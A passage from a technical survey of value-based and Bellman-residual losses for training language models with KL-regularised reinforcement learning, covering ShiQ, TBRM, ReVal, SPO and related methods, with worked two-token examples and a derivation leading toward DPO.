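The KL penalty allows a multi-step equation that needs no such weights. Let w_t be the log-ratio of token t, and define the model's estimate of the soft value as

V_ℓ(s) = β [v_ℓ(s) − v_ref(s)]

At the optimum, this equals the true soft value, because adding Q/β to the reference logits raises the log-partition by V/β. Each logit is the token's log-probability plus the log-partition, and substituting this into the shifted equation gives

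V_ℓ(s_t) − V_ℓ(s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, a_t) − β w_t

Adding these equations over a stretch of the response, from token t to token u − 1, cancels all the values in between:

V_ℓ(s_t) − V_ℓ(s_u) = Σ_{k=t}^{u−1} [r(s_k, a_k) − β w_k]

This is path consistency. For a stretch that runs to the end of a response with a single final reward, it becomes

V_ℓ(s_t) = R(x, y) − β Σ_{k≥t} w_k

Nachum and colleagues built a learning method on this kind of equation in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The equation holds for every trajectory, including bad ones. In ordinary Q-learning, the value of a state equals the reward plus the value of the next state only if the agent takes the best action. After a worse action, the sum is too low. With the KL penalty, the formula for the best policy gives V(s) = Q(s, a) − β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] for every token. A poor token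 has a low soft Q-value, but the optimal policy also makes it less probable than the reference model does, so the log term makes up the difference exactly.

The four responses of the two-token example all give the same starting value:

| Response | Reward R | Sum of log-ratios under π* | R minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.792 | 0.693 | 1.099 |
| ab | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| ba | 0.693 | −0.405 | 1.099 |
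| bb | 0 | −1.099 | 1.099 |

Path consistency needs no importance weights, because they correct an average taken over the wrong distribution, and path consistency holds for each response separately. The distribution of the data still matters in practice, because it determines which responses count most when the model cannot satisfy all the equations at once. If replies from a user or a tool are random, the equality holds only on average over those replies, as with the one-step equation.

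When the reward comes only at the end, path consistency also gives the value of a partial response, which is the starting value plus β times the sum of the log-ratios so far. In the example, the value after a first *a* is 1.099 + 0.405 = 1.504, as before. *VIMPO* (2026) trains a model using the values its policy implies. It takes the starting value from a group of sampled responses and sets the value at the end of each response to zero.

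Guo and colleagues applied path consistency to a text model's logits in 2022, in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*. They had a single-step loss and a multi-step loss that ran from each position to the end of the text. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, who add a reference model, the multi-step loss is

Σ_t [v_old(s_t) − Σ_{k≥t} r(s_k, a_k)/β + Σ_{k≥t} w_k]²

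Here v_old is the log-partition from a frozen copy of the network, so each round of training changes only the log-probabilities. Guo and colleagues used an entropy bonus and no reference model. The later losses add a penalty for diverging from a reference model and drop the frozen copy.

### ShiQ: one squared residual for every suffix

ShiQ's final loss squares the difference between the two sides of path consistency at every position:

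L_ShiQ(ℓ) = E_D Σ_t [R(x, y) − β Σ_{k≥t} w_k − V_ℓ(s_t)]²

Each term covers the response from token t to the end. If some rewards come before the end, the sum of the rewards from token t onwards replaces R. The final reward appears in every term, so it reaches the first token in the first update.

The residual for a suffix is the sum of all the one-step residuals in it. Any logits that satisfy the one-step equation therefore also satisfy the multi-step one. Clavier and colleagues prove the converse in their Theorem 4. At the last token, the two equations are identical. At any earlier token, subtracting the equation for the next suffix leaves the one-step equation. The solution is therefore the same unique set of logits as before, and its softmax is the optimal policy. (The theorem as printed has the index t inside the sum where k is meant. The loss itself has the correct index.)

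The suffixes overlap, so the log-probability of token k appears in k of the squared terms. At the start of training, all the residuals equal R, so the gradient on the thousandth token's log-probability is a thousand times the gradient on the first token's. As the value estimates improve, the residuals at different positions start to differ. Once the model has learned that a partial solution will almost certainly succeed, the residuals for the suffixes that follow are small, and the remaining tokens get little extra credit from them.

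### TBRM: one squared residual for the whole response

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), which Yuan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses only one residual per response. It starts from the logit loss, without the shift. Divided by β, and with the sign reversed, the one-step residual of that loss is

v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ℓ(s_{t+1}) + w_t − r(s_t, a_t)/β

TBRM adds up these residuals before squaring. The intermediate log-partitions cancel, which leaves

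L_TBRM(ℓ) = E_D [v_ℓ(x) − R(x, y)/β + Σ_t w_t]²

The first term, the log-partition at the prompt, is the starting value divided by β. The loss needs only the total reward of a response.

We can compute both losses for aa, again with β = 1 and reference logits of 0. At the start, the log-ratios and ShiQ's estimated values are all zero, so both of ShiQ's residuals are 1.792 and its loss is 2 · 1.792² ≈ 6.42. For TBRM, the log-partition at the prompt is ln 2, so the residual is 0.693 − 1.792 = −1.099 and the loss is about 1.21.

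At the optimum, the log-ratios of the two tokens are 0.405 and 0.288. ShiQ's residuals are

1.792 − (0.405 + 0.288) − 1.099 = 0 and 1.792 − 0.288 − 1.504 = 0

For TBRM, the log-partition at the prompt is 1.099, and the residual is 1.099 − 1.792 + 0.693 = 0. Both losses vanish.

We take one gradient step on aa from the starting point, with a learning rate of 0.1, to see how the losses distribute credit. Both tokens have probability 0.5 before the step.

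| Loss | Loss at the start | Probability of first *a* after one step | Probability of second *a* after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, one-step | 3.21 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ShiQ | 6.42 | 0.589 | 0.672 |
| TBRM | 1.21 | 0.555 | 0.555 |

TBRM multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability in a response by the same number, much as REINFORCE does with a baseline, so it can't tell from a single response which token mattered. It learns this by comparing responses, because the token probabilities have to bring the residual to zero for aa, ab, ba and bb together.

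Clavier and colleagues tested a loss of this kind as a variant of ShiQ, keeping only the term for the full response. Their Theorem 5 states that any logits that minimise it give the optimal policy, provided the data have the same support as the reference model. They leave open whether those logits are unique, but for responses of more than one token they are not, because adding a constant to all the logits at a later position changes neither the probabilities nor the log-partition at the prompt. The log-partitions at later positions therefore need not equal soft values, although under ShiQ they must. For a model trained this way, the value of a partial response has to be computed from the starting value and the log-ratios.

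### One update in pseudocode

The two losses require nearly the same code. In the following sketch, T is the number of tokens in the response y.

```
draw a batch of (x, y, R) from a dataset, a replay buffer or the model
for each (x, y, R) in the batch:
    logits     = model(x, y)              # one row per token of y
    ref_logits = reference(x, y)          # no gradient
    v, v_ref   = logsumexp of each row of logits and of ref_logits
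    w[t]       = (logits[t, y[t]] - v[t]) - (ref_logits[t, y[t]] - v_ref[t])
    tail[t]    = w[t] + w[t+1] + ... + w[T]
    if ShiQ:
        residual[t] = R - β * tail[t] - β * (v[t] - v_ref[t])
        add the sum over t of residual[t]² to the loss
    if TBRM:
        add (v[1] - R/β + tail[1])² to the loss
divide the loss by the number of tokens (ShiQ) or responses (TBRM)
take one gradient step on the model's parameters
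```

The gradient flows through both the log-probabilities and the log-partitions of the model being trained. A single running sum from the last token to the first gives the sum from each token to the end, so ShiQ needs no more passes through the networks than TBRM.

### ReVal: a whole-response loss with a corrected start

TBRM has the same offset problem as the logit loss, because pretraining leaves v_ℓ(x) at an arbitrary level. If the reference logits in the example are 5 instead of 0, the first residual for aa is 5.693 − 1.792 = 3.901. This residual is now positive, so the first gradient step makes the best response less probable.

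Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, address this with a method called ReVal. They describe it as combining stepwise signals with a trajectory-level signal. The stepwise part is an extra reward for every token:

e(s, a) = log π_ref(a|s) + v_ref(s) − v_ref(s′)

The first two terms add up to the reference model's logit. The reference logits therefore already satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the reward e, and after adding the task reward, the model has to learn only the difference that the task makes. But ReVal sums the one-step residuals over the response before squaring, as TBRM does, and the intermediate values of v_ref cancel. The resulting loss is

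L_ReVal(ℓ) = E_D [v_ℓ(x) − v_ref(x) + Σ_t w_t − R(x, y)/β]²

Only the term −v_ref(x) remains from the stepwise part, so the loss does not test consistency at each token separately. The loss equals the whole-response variant of ShiQ divided by β². In the example, its first residual for aa is −1.792 regardless of the level of the reference logits.

When all rewards are zero, the reference policy is the optimal solution for TBRM, although Wang, Li and colleagues assert that it is not. A loss of zero on all responses requires π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(−v_ℓ(x)) for every y. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, v_ℓ(x) must be zero, and the two policies are then the same. The difficulty with TBRM is that, with zero rewards, every response to a prompt starts with the same residual, v_ref(x), so small batches disturb the policy just as they do under the logit loss. Wang, Li and colleagues trained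 with TBRM for 600 steps with all rewards fixed at zero, and the KL divergence from the reference model did not converge to zero. This is good evidence of a practical problem, but it is compatible with TBRM having the correct optimum.

Wang, Li and colleagues note that when the reward is zero, the loss pulls a response back towards its reference probability instead of making it less probable, but this is true only if every answer to the prompt earns zero. If some answers are correct, the starting value V(x) is positive, and the residual for a wrong answer is zero only when its log-ratio is −V(x)/β, which puts its probability well below the reference. At the start of training, however, the estimate of V(x) is zero, so a wrong answer produces no gradient. For one of their two models, they subtracted the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, which makes the reward for a wrong answer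 negative from the first update. Subtracting a constant for each prompt does not change the optimal policy, and in their comparison it worked better than rewards of 0 and 1.

### TBRM's guarantee

Squaring only the total residual allows large errors at different tokens to cancel. This is harmless if the total is zero for every possible response, but a real dataset contains only a sample, and the total is never exactly zero. Yuan and colleagues therefore bound how much a policy can lose. Write ε(y) for the TBRM residual of a response. Then, for the policy π of any set of logits,

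J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 2β max |E[ε(y)]|

where the maximum is over two ways of generating the responses, from π* and from π itself. Training controls something else, the average of ε² over responses from the policy μ that produced the data. Going from one to the other costs a factor that depends on how much the policies differ. For any policy p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(E_p[ε])² ≤ [1 + χ²(p ‖ μ)] E_μ[ε²]

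The χ²-divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions, and 1 + χ²(p ‖ μ) is the sum of p(i)²/μ(i) over all outcomes i. For whole responses, this factor can grow exponentially with length. Suppose μ gives two tokens equal probability at each position, while p gives them probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Each position then multiplies the factor by 1.25, so it reaches about 5 billion at 100 tokens. Yuan and colleagues conjecture that a loss as simple as TBRM had received so little attention because researchers feared this growth.

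Their answer is a change-of-trajectory-measure lemma, which sharpens a 2025 result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. Let f be any function of a state and an action, let H be the number of steps, and let d_t be the distribution of the state and action at step t under a given policy. The lemma states that

(E_p[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)])² ≤ [1 + Σ_t χ²(d_t^p ‖ d_t^μ)] · E_μ[(Σ_t f(s_t, a_t))²]

The mismatches at different steps now add up instead of multiplying. The total of f equals its expected value at the start plus one surprise per step, where a surprise is the change in the expected total after one more action and its result. Under μ, each surprise averages zero given everything that came before, so the products of different surprises also average zero. The mean square of the total is therefore the sum of the mean squares of its parts, and if the sum is small, every part's mean square is small too. The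 proof then changes from μ to p separately at each step and combines the steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Applied to the residuals, the lemma leads to Theorem 2 of the TBRM paper. With high probability, the trained policy π satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Õ(√(H · C(μ) · (β² ε_opt + H² d/N)))

Here N is the number of responses, d is the number of parameters, and ε_opt is the gap between the loss that training reached and the lowest possible loss. C(μ) is one plus the largest χ²-divergence at any step between a policy the model can represent and the data policy. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

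### What the lemma achieves for text

The lemma helps when different histories lead to the same state. A robot can reach the same square of a grid by many routes, so two policies that take different routes may still visit each square with similar frequency. In text generation, different histories never lead to the same state, because the state is the prompt with all the tokens so far. The last state and the last token together contain the whole response, so the mismatch at the last step is the same whole-response mismatch that the lemma was supposed to avoid.

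In the two-token example, with μ as the uniform reference model and p as the optimal policy, the divergence is 0.25 at the first step and 0.389 at the second. The lemma's factor is therefore 1 + 0.25 + 0.389 = 1.639, which is worse than the plain Cauchy–Schwarz factor of 1.389. For a single response to a prompt, the lemma is correct but does not remove the exponential factor.

The cost can nevertheless be moderate for a different reason, which is the shape of the optimal policy. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that the reference model answers correctly with probability q. The optimal policy makes no response more than 1/q times as probable as the reference model does, because

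π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β) / [q exp(1/β) + 1 − q] ≤ 1/q

If the reference model produced the data, the whole-response factor for π* is therefore at most 1/q, however long the responses are. This limit is 10 for a problem that the model solves one time in ten, but the factor can reach a million for a problem that it solves one time in a million. The bound on J also depends on the mismatch between the data and the trained policy, and adding fresh responses from recent versions of the trained model keeps that mismatch small.

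### Realizability and coverage in practice

The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters gives exactly the optimal soft Q-values. This is a strong assumption for reasoning tasks. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a small β, the optimal probability of a token is nearly proportional to its reference probability times the chance that the reference model answers correctly after that token. The network would have to represent this chance exactly after every partial solution to every problem. Yuan and colleagues note that the assumption can be relaxed to hold approximately, which adds an error.

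The theorem also requires training to come close to the lowest possible loss, which is not guaranteed because a neural network's loss is not convex. Its bound is also too loose to be useful at practical scales. In one of their experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters for 760 steps with 128 responses per step, or about 97,000 responses of up to 2,048 tokens each. For a run of this size, the bound is about 25 million, even with perfect coverage and perfect optimisation and before including the hidden constants. No policy can gain more than 1 on a task that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Bounds that depend on the number of parameters are often this loose for neural networks. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it cannot predict how well a particular training run will turn out.

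For anyone choosing data, coverage means including both correct and wrong responses to the same prompts. If a dataset contains only correct solutions, each with a reward of 1, the model can bring ReVal's or ShiQ's loss to zero by predicting a value of 1 everywhere and leaving its policy unchanged, without learning which responses to avoid. A prompt with only wrong responses in the data is equally uninformative, because a value of zero and an unchanged policy fit it perfectly.

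Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ only on fixed datasets. In the TBRM experiments, Yuan and colleagues instead generated new responses at every step and used each batch once, so their results do not test the theorem's claim about arbitrary off-policy data.

ReVal is between the two. It keeps a replay buffer of 5,120 earlier responses, and each round adds 1,024 new ones and discards the oldest. Each round has two updates, one on the new responses and one on a sample from the buffer. A response therefore contributes to about two updates on average and leaves after five rounds. Reuse saves time because generating responses takes longer than updating the model. In a test with one response per prompt, Wang, Li and colleagues measured 36.8 seconds for generation and 2.8 seconds for an update.

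Data that are at most five rounds old are only mildly off-policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports effective training when the model that generates the responses is more than 400 gradient steps behind the model being trained. Its algorithm is closely related to the whole-response losses but supplies the starting value differently. The result suggests that such losses can tolerate much older data than ReVal uses, but it does not show that this holds when the starting value comes from the model's own logits.

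## What replaces the value network?

PPO trains a value network because it needs a prediction for every partial response. A loss on whole responses needs only one prediction per prompt, the soft value V(x). TBRM, ReVal and the other whole-response losses share the form

L(π) = E_D [V̂(x) + β Σ_t w_t − R(x, y)]²

where V̂(x) is an estimate of V(x) and w_t is the log-ratio of token t. They differ mainly in where V̂(x) comes from.

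| Source of V̂(x) | Formula | Extra cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-partition | β [v_ℓ(x) − v_ref(x)] | none | the model must learn the level of its logits |
| Samples, exact formula | β log of the mean of exp(R_i/β) | many responses per prompt | small samples miss rare high rewards |
| Samples, mean reward | mean of R_i | several responses per prompt | the mean is too low unless β is large |
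| Subtraction | none, since V(x) cancels | a second response to each prompt | the data fix only differences between responses |
| Second network | V_φ(x) | another network in memory | the network's predictions can be wrong |

TBRM uses β v_ℓ(x) in the first row, without subtracting the reference model's log-partition.

REINFORCE can subtract any baseline without bias only when the current model generates the responses, so a rough value estimate may not be good enough for responses from another source. An error in V̂(x) adds a multiple of the average gradient of log π(y|x) to the update. This average is zero over the model's own responses, because their probabilities sum to one, but it is generally not zero over other responses. An estimate that is too high then makes all the responses in the data less probable, good and bad alike, and one that is too low makes them all more probable.

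Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, bound the damage. Let μ be the policy that produced the data, let π̂ minimise the loss for a fixed V̂, and let V^π̂(x) be the average of R − β Σ w_t over the data when π̂ supplies the log-ratios. Then

|log π̂(y|x) − log π*(y|x)| ≤ (2/β) max |(V^π̂(x) − V̂(x)) (1 − π̂(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

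where the maximum is over responses. The bound is zero if the value is right or if the trained policy matches the data policy. Otherwise, a small β magnifies the error. With β = 0.01, a value error of 0.05 allows a log-probability to be wrong by 10 when the second factor is 1.

### Estimating the value from samples

Since V(x) = β log Z(x), and Z(x) is an average over the reference model's responses, we can sample n responses from that model and compute

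V̂(x) = β log [(1/n) Σ_i exp(R_i/β)]

Yuan and colleagues write this formula with a sum instead of the mean, which would make the estimate too high by β log n.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds with probability q, the exact value is β log(1 − q + q exp(1/β)). With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.54. An estimate from eight sampled responses is 0 if none is correct, which happens 92% of the time, and 0.79 if one is correct. The estimate averages only about 0.06 because the logarithm is concave and rare successes dominate the sum.

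Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, avoid most of this error by sampling 800 responses per prompt before training starts. Their reward is 0 for a program that passes all its tests and −1 for one that fails. If Ŝ is the fraction of the 800 that pass, the estimate is

V̂(x) = β log [Ŝ + (1 − Ŝ) exp(−1/β)]

β is set to 1/ln 100,000, or about 0.087, so exp(−1/β) is 0.00001. Even 800 samples are too few for the hardest problems. One success among them gives a value estimate of −0.58, and no success gives −1. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the true value is −0.60, but about 45% of the time the 800 samples contain no success. When that happens, the loss for a correct program is zero only if the program is 100,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model, whereas the right factor is about 990.

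For 10,000 prompts, this procedure requires eight million responses. Later runs can reuse the results if the reference model stays the same. With rewards of this kind, they can also change β, because the formula needs only the success rate. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes another method, A*-PO, that also estimates the optimal value offline. It then trains by regression with a single new response per prompt.

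### Kimi k1.5's mean reward

Moonshot AI used a simpler estimate to train its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. The company replaced V(x) with the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*). In each training round, the model from the start of that round is the reference and also generates the responses.

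The mean reward is never above V(x), and it approaches V(x) only as β grows. In the two-token example, the mean is 0.896 and V(x) is 1.099. With a reward of 0 or 1, a success rate of 10% and β = 0.1, the mean is 0.10 and V(x) is 0.77. Using the mean as the estimate of V(x) would then require correct answers to become e⁹ ≈ 8,100 times as probable. This is impossible because they already have a tenth of the total probability, so minimising the loss produces a compromise instead.

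Xu and colleagues derive that compromise exactly. With unlimited samples, the resulting policy maximises

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (λ/2β) χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ ≥ 0 depends on the rewards. The additional χ² penalty discourages large increases in probability. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a small β, λ/β is approximately q(1 − q), so the penalty remains even when the KL penalty almost disappears. In the example with a 10% success rate, one round makes correct answers about 7.5 times as probable and leaves wrong answers with 28% of their former probability. Accuracy rises to 75%. With the exact V(x), it would rise to 99.96%.

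The slower update can be an advantage, because the exact formula needs roughly 1/q responses to give a stable estimate. Xu and colleagues compared the two estimates on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and only 16 responses per prompt. Training with the less accurate mean reward was stable, while training with the exact formula was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger β.

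### Cancelling the value

Two responses y and y′ to the same prompt share the same V(x), so subtracting one residual from the other removes it:

[R(x, y) − R(x, y′) − β (Σ w_t − Σ w′_t)]²

Methods that learn from preference pairs compare two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's soft value cancels. These methods don't need to estimate that value or train a second network, but they can't learn from a prompt with only one response.

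The loss constrains only the differences between log-ratios. If it is zero for every possible pair of responses, their common level is also fixed, because probabilities must sum to one. If the data leave out some responses, the loss doesn't determine that level. Suppose the data for the two-token example contain only *aa* and *ab*. The loss is zero for the optimal policy, which gives them probabilities of 50% and 25%, but also for a policy that gives them 2% and 1% and puts the other 97% on the two worse responses.

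Xu and colleagues also mention a method by Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) that estimates the value V̂(x) as the average of the residuals R − β Σ w_t over a group of responses. This is equivalent to subtracting the residuals in pairs, because the squared deviations of n residuals from their mean add up to the sum of the squared differences over all pairs, divided by n. The gradients also match, even if the mean is treated as a constant, because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

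### Training a second network

A second network can learn V(x) alongside the policy. Richemond and colleagues call their version Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). They replace V̂(x) with a network V_φ(x) and minimise the loss over both sets of parameters. In Theorem 1, they state that (π*, V) is the only global minimum if the data have the same support as the reference model. The two networks can therefore train without any constraint linking them. For a fixed policy, V_φ(x) learns the average of R − β Σ w_t over the data by ordinary regression, with no exponentials. This average becomes the soft value only as the policy becomes optimal.

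DRO treats a response as a single action. Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), introduced by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, trains a value for every partial response by minimising

Σ_t [V_φ(s_t) + β w_t − r(s_t, a_t) − V_φ(s_{t+1})]²

Ji and colleagues replace the next state's value with a λ-return. They found that λ = 1 worked best, which uses the actual rewards and log-ratios up to the end of the response. Lowering λ to 0.95 reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 64.5% to 60.2%. A plausible reason is that a final reward 100 tokens away is then weighted by 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.006, so it has almost no direct effect.

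DQO also uses importance weights, although path consistency does not need them. Until the policy is optimal, the value network learns an average over old data, which is not the value of the current policy. Ji and colleagues therefore weight each response by its probability ratio and cap the weight at e ≈ 2.72. Leaving the weights out of the policy loss lowered the GSM8K score by more than 3.8 percentage points. The cap limits large weights but not small ones, so a response that has become a thousand times less probable counts for only a thousandth as much.

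*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents OREO, which uses path consistency without importance weights. The value network learns to predict R − β Σ_{k≥t} w_k at every position. The policy loss squares the same residual but treats the later log-ratios as constants, so only w_t has a gradient. Each token's log-probability therefore receives a gradient from one term, and later tokens do not get the extra weight they have in ShiQ.

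All three methods must store and update another network. Richemond and colleagues tested whether DRO could avoid this by using the policy's logits as value outputs. They trained models of 770 million parameters for 10,000 steps, and another language model compared their responses with the starting model's. The versions with one network won 55.5% and 57.6% of the comparisons, while those with two networks won 72.1% and 76.6%. This is direct evidence against sharing, though from small models. The shared logits may have started at an arbitrary level, which could explain part of the gap. Clavier and colleagues found that their own loss did worse without a correction for this.

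### Soft Policy Optimization

The method of Cohen and colleagues, Soft Policy Optimization (SPO), uses no second network and ignores the level of the logits. It computes the value of every partial response from the sampled V̂(x) and the log-ratios so far:

U_0 = V̂(x) and U_t = V̂(x) + β Σ_{k≤t} w_k

Cohen and colleagues call this the cumulative Q-parameterisation. U_t is the model's estimate of the soft Q-value of token t. Because the only reward comes at the end, U_t also estimates the soft value of the state that the token leads to. The increment βw_t estimates the token's soft advantage, which is its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state in which the model chose it. For the optimal policy, βw_t equals the soft advantage exactly, by the formula for π*.

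In the two-token example, the optimal policy gives the first token of *aa* a probability of 3/4, up from 1/2, so its soft advantage is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The second token's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives an advantage of ln (4/3) ≈ 0.288. Starting from V(x) = ln 3, the values are

U_0 = ln 3 ≈ 1.099, U_1 = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.504, U_2 = ln 6 ≈ 1.792

The last number is the reward of *aa*. For *bb*, the advantages are −0.693 and −0.405, and the value falls from 1.099 to 0.405 and then to 0.

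These values satisfy path consistency for any parameters of the network, including random ones. For t < u, subtracting the definitions gives

U_u − U_t = β Σ_{k=t+1}^{u} w_k

which is the equation for a stretch of the response without rewards.

They also satisfy the soft Bellman equation at every interior token. Let s be the state after t tokens, and let U_{t+1}(a) be the value after adding token a. Then

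β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(U_{t+1}(a)/β)

= U_t + β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)

= U_t + β log Σ_a π(a|s) = U_t

The first step takes U_t out of the sum, because it is the same for every next token. The reference probabilities then cancel, leaving the model's own probabilities, which always sum to one because they come from a softmax. The proof would fail with arbitrary numbers in place of the log-ratios.

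An interior residual that is always zero has no gradient, so adding it to the loss would not affect training. The reward enters only through the final condition U_T = R(x, y). If this condition holds for every response, all the earlier values are correct too, because the soft Bellman equation determines the values after T − 1 tokens from the final ones, then the values after T − 2 tokens, and so on back to the prompt. A wrong V̂(x) therefore makes a perfect fit impossible, since this backward calculation must end at the true V(x).

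### Two losses for the final value

The squared version of the loss is [U_T − R(x, y)]². It equals ReVal's loss multiplied by β², except that a fixed number from sampling replaces the log-partition term.

The second version treats values as probabilities. With rewards of 0 and −1, p = exp(R/β) lies between 0 and 1, and Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a response counts as a success. It is 1 for a correct program and 0.00001 for a wrong one. The model's estimate is p̂ = exp(U_T/β), and the binary cross-entropy is

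−p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)

U_T can rise above zero during training, which would make p̂ greater than 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore clip p̂ just below 1, let the gradient pass as if there were no clipping, and change the first term so that it never rewards a value above zero.

The squared loss and cross-entropy emphasise different responses. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, U_T starts at about −0.40 for every response. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to U_T then has magnitude 0.8 for a correct program and 1.2 for a wrong one. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to U_T/β has magnitude 1 for a correct program and about 0.01 for a wrong one. Cross-entropy therefore gives most of the weight to the rare success, while under the squared loss a batch of failures changes the model a great deal.

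Cohen and colleagues also tried a squared loss at every position, with R minus the later advantages as a fixed target for U_t. The error at each position is then U_T − R, so this version adds no information and only gives earlier tokens more weight. A target at an intermediate position helps only if it comes from a source other than R and the later advantages. They obtained such targets by generating ten continuations from selected points in a response and counting the successes. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) likewise trains on values for individual reasoning steps, and re-estimates them each round with the latest version of the model.

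### Why some methods train consistency and SPO does not

ShiQ, DQO and OREO train the model to make interior values consistent. SPO does not need this training, because it calculates its values from the log-ratios. DQO and OREO store values in a second network, and ShiQ stores them in the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax output. In all three methods, a value can change without changing the policy, so it can be inconsistent with the log-ratios until training corrects this.

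Suppose the model in the two-token example has the optimal policy but its logits are the log-probabilities, so the log-partition is 0 in every state. With reference logits of 0, ShiQ's value estimate is −ln 2 ≈ −0.693 everywhere, although the correct value of the prompt is 1.099. For *aa*, ShiQ's residuals are 1.792 and 2.197, and its loss is 8.04. SPO's loss is zero for the same model, provided V̂(x) is correct.

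Values can satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly and still be wrong. Before training, all log-ratios are zero, so SPO assigns the same value, V̂(x), to every partial response, whether or not it contains a mistake. These values satisfy the equation but contain no information about the text. That information comes only from final rewards, and the squared loss gives every token in a response the same credit, as in TBRM.

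### Values for unfamiliar prompts

Estimating a prompt's value by sampling requires sampled responses to that prompt. The log-partition gives a value for every prompt, but it must predict how well the model will do before the model generates any of its response. In the longest run described earlier, Yuan and colleagues used about 97,000 responses to 17,400 problems, or between five and six per problem. That is too few to estimate a single problem's difficulty well from its own rewards, so the estimate depends largely on generalisation from other problems. Cohen and colleagues considered reading the prompt's value from the model but chose sampling because, they say, learning accurate values that generalise is hard.

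A model can answer new test problems accurately even if its log-partition is badly wrong, because the level of the logits does not affect the text. ReVal worked better when its developers subtracted each prompt's average reward, which is indirect evidence that the log-partition had not quickly learned each prompt's value. If it had, the subtraction should have made little difference.

The evidence for separate value networks is better. Wang, Hao and colleagues used OREO's network to choose between possible next steps on 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Keeping the seven highest-valued partial solutions at each step raised accuracy by 17.9% relative to always taking the most probable token. The network's values were therefore informative on problems outside its training data, though a partial solution gives it more information than a prompt alone.

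Wang, Hao and colleagues also compared these values with values computed from log-ratios, as in SPO. After an incorrect step in one problem, the network's value fell from 0.816 to 0.385, while the value from log-ratios changed much less. In a harder problem, only the network's values favored the correct step. They suggest that the output layer limits the policy, because the policy must compute the probabilities of all next tokens from one internal state, whereas the value network processes the text with the new step included. A log-partition at the next position also depends on that longer text, so this explanation does not apply to ShiQ's values in the same way. The comparison covers a few selected cases, and the log-ratios came from a policy trained alongside a value network, not from SPO.

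## How do preference comparisons enter the objective?

The losses described so far need a numerical reward for every response, but human labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt. A developer can train a reward model on these comparisons and use its scores as rewards in ShiQ, TBRM or another Bellman loss. Each response then has its own score, so one response per prompt is enough. Alternatively, the developer can put the comparisons directly into the language model's loss, without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known loss of this kind, also follows from the soft Bellman equation.

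### The Bradley–Terry model

Both approaches need an assumption about how rewards determine choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which a labeller prefers response y to response y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 73%, and if they differ by 3, with probability 95%. Training a reward model means minimising −log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs, where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one.

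The reward model's scores are imperfect. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It agreed with the labels on 89.1% of the training pairs but only 72.8% of the validation pairs.

The level of the scores is also arbitrary for each prompt, because the preference model depends only on reward differences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but does change the prompt's soft value. If a reward model scores every answer to one prompt 3 points higher, a model trained with a loss on single responses has to learn those 3 points as part of V(x).

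### From the soft Bellman equation to DPO

The original 2023 derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss token by token in 2024. The steps below follow the 2024 derivation but keep β log π_ref out of the reward, as in the earlier equations.

Inverting the soft Bellman equation expresses the reward through Q:

r(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})

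The formula for the optimal policy gives Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t) + β w_t, where w_t is the log-ratio of token t under π*. Substituting this for Q leaves

r(s_t, a_t) = V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) + β w_t

Adding these equations over all the tokens of a response cancels the intermediate values, as in path consistency. Writing W(y) for the sum of the log-ratios, we get

R(x, y) = V(x) + β W(y)

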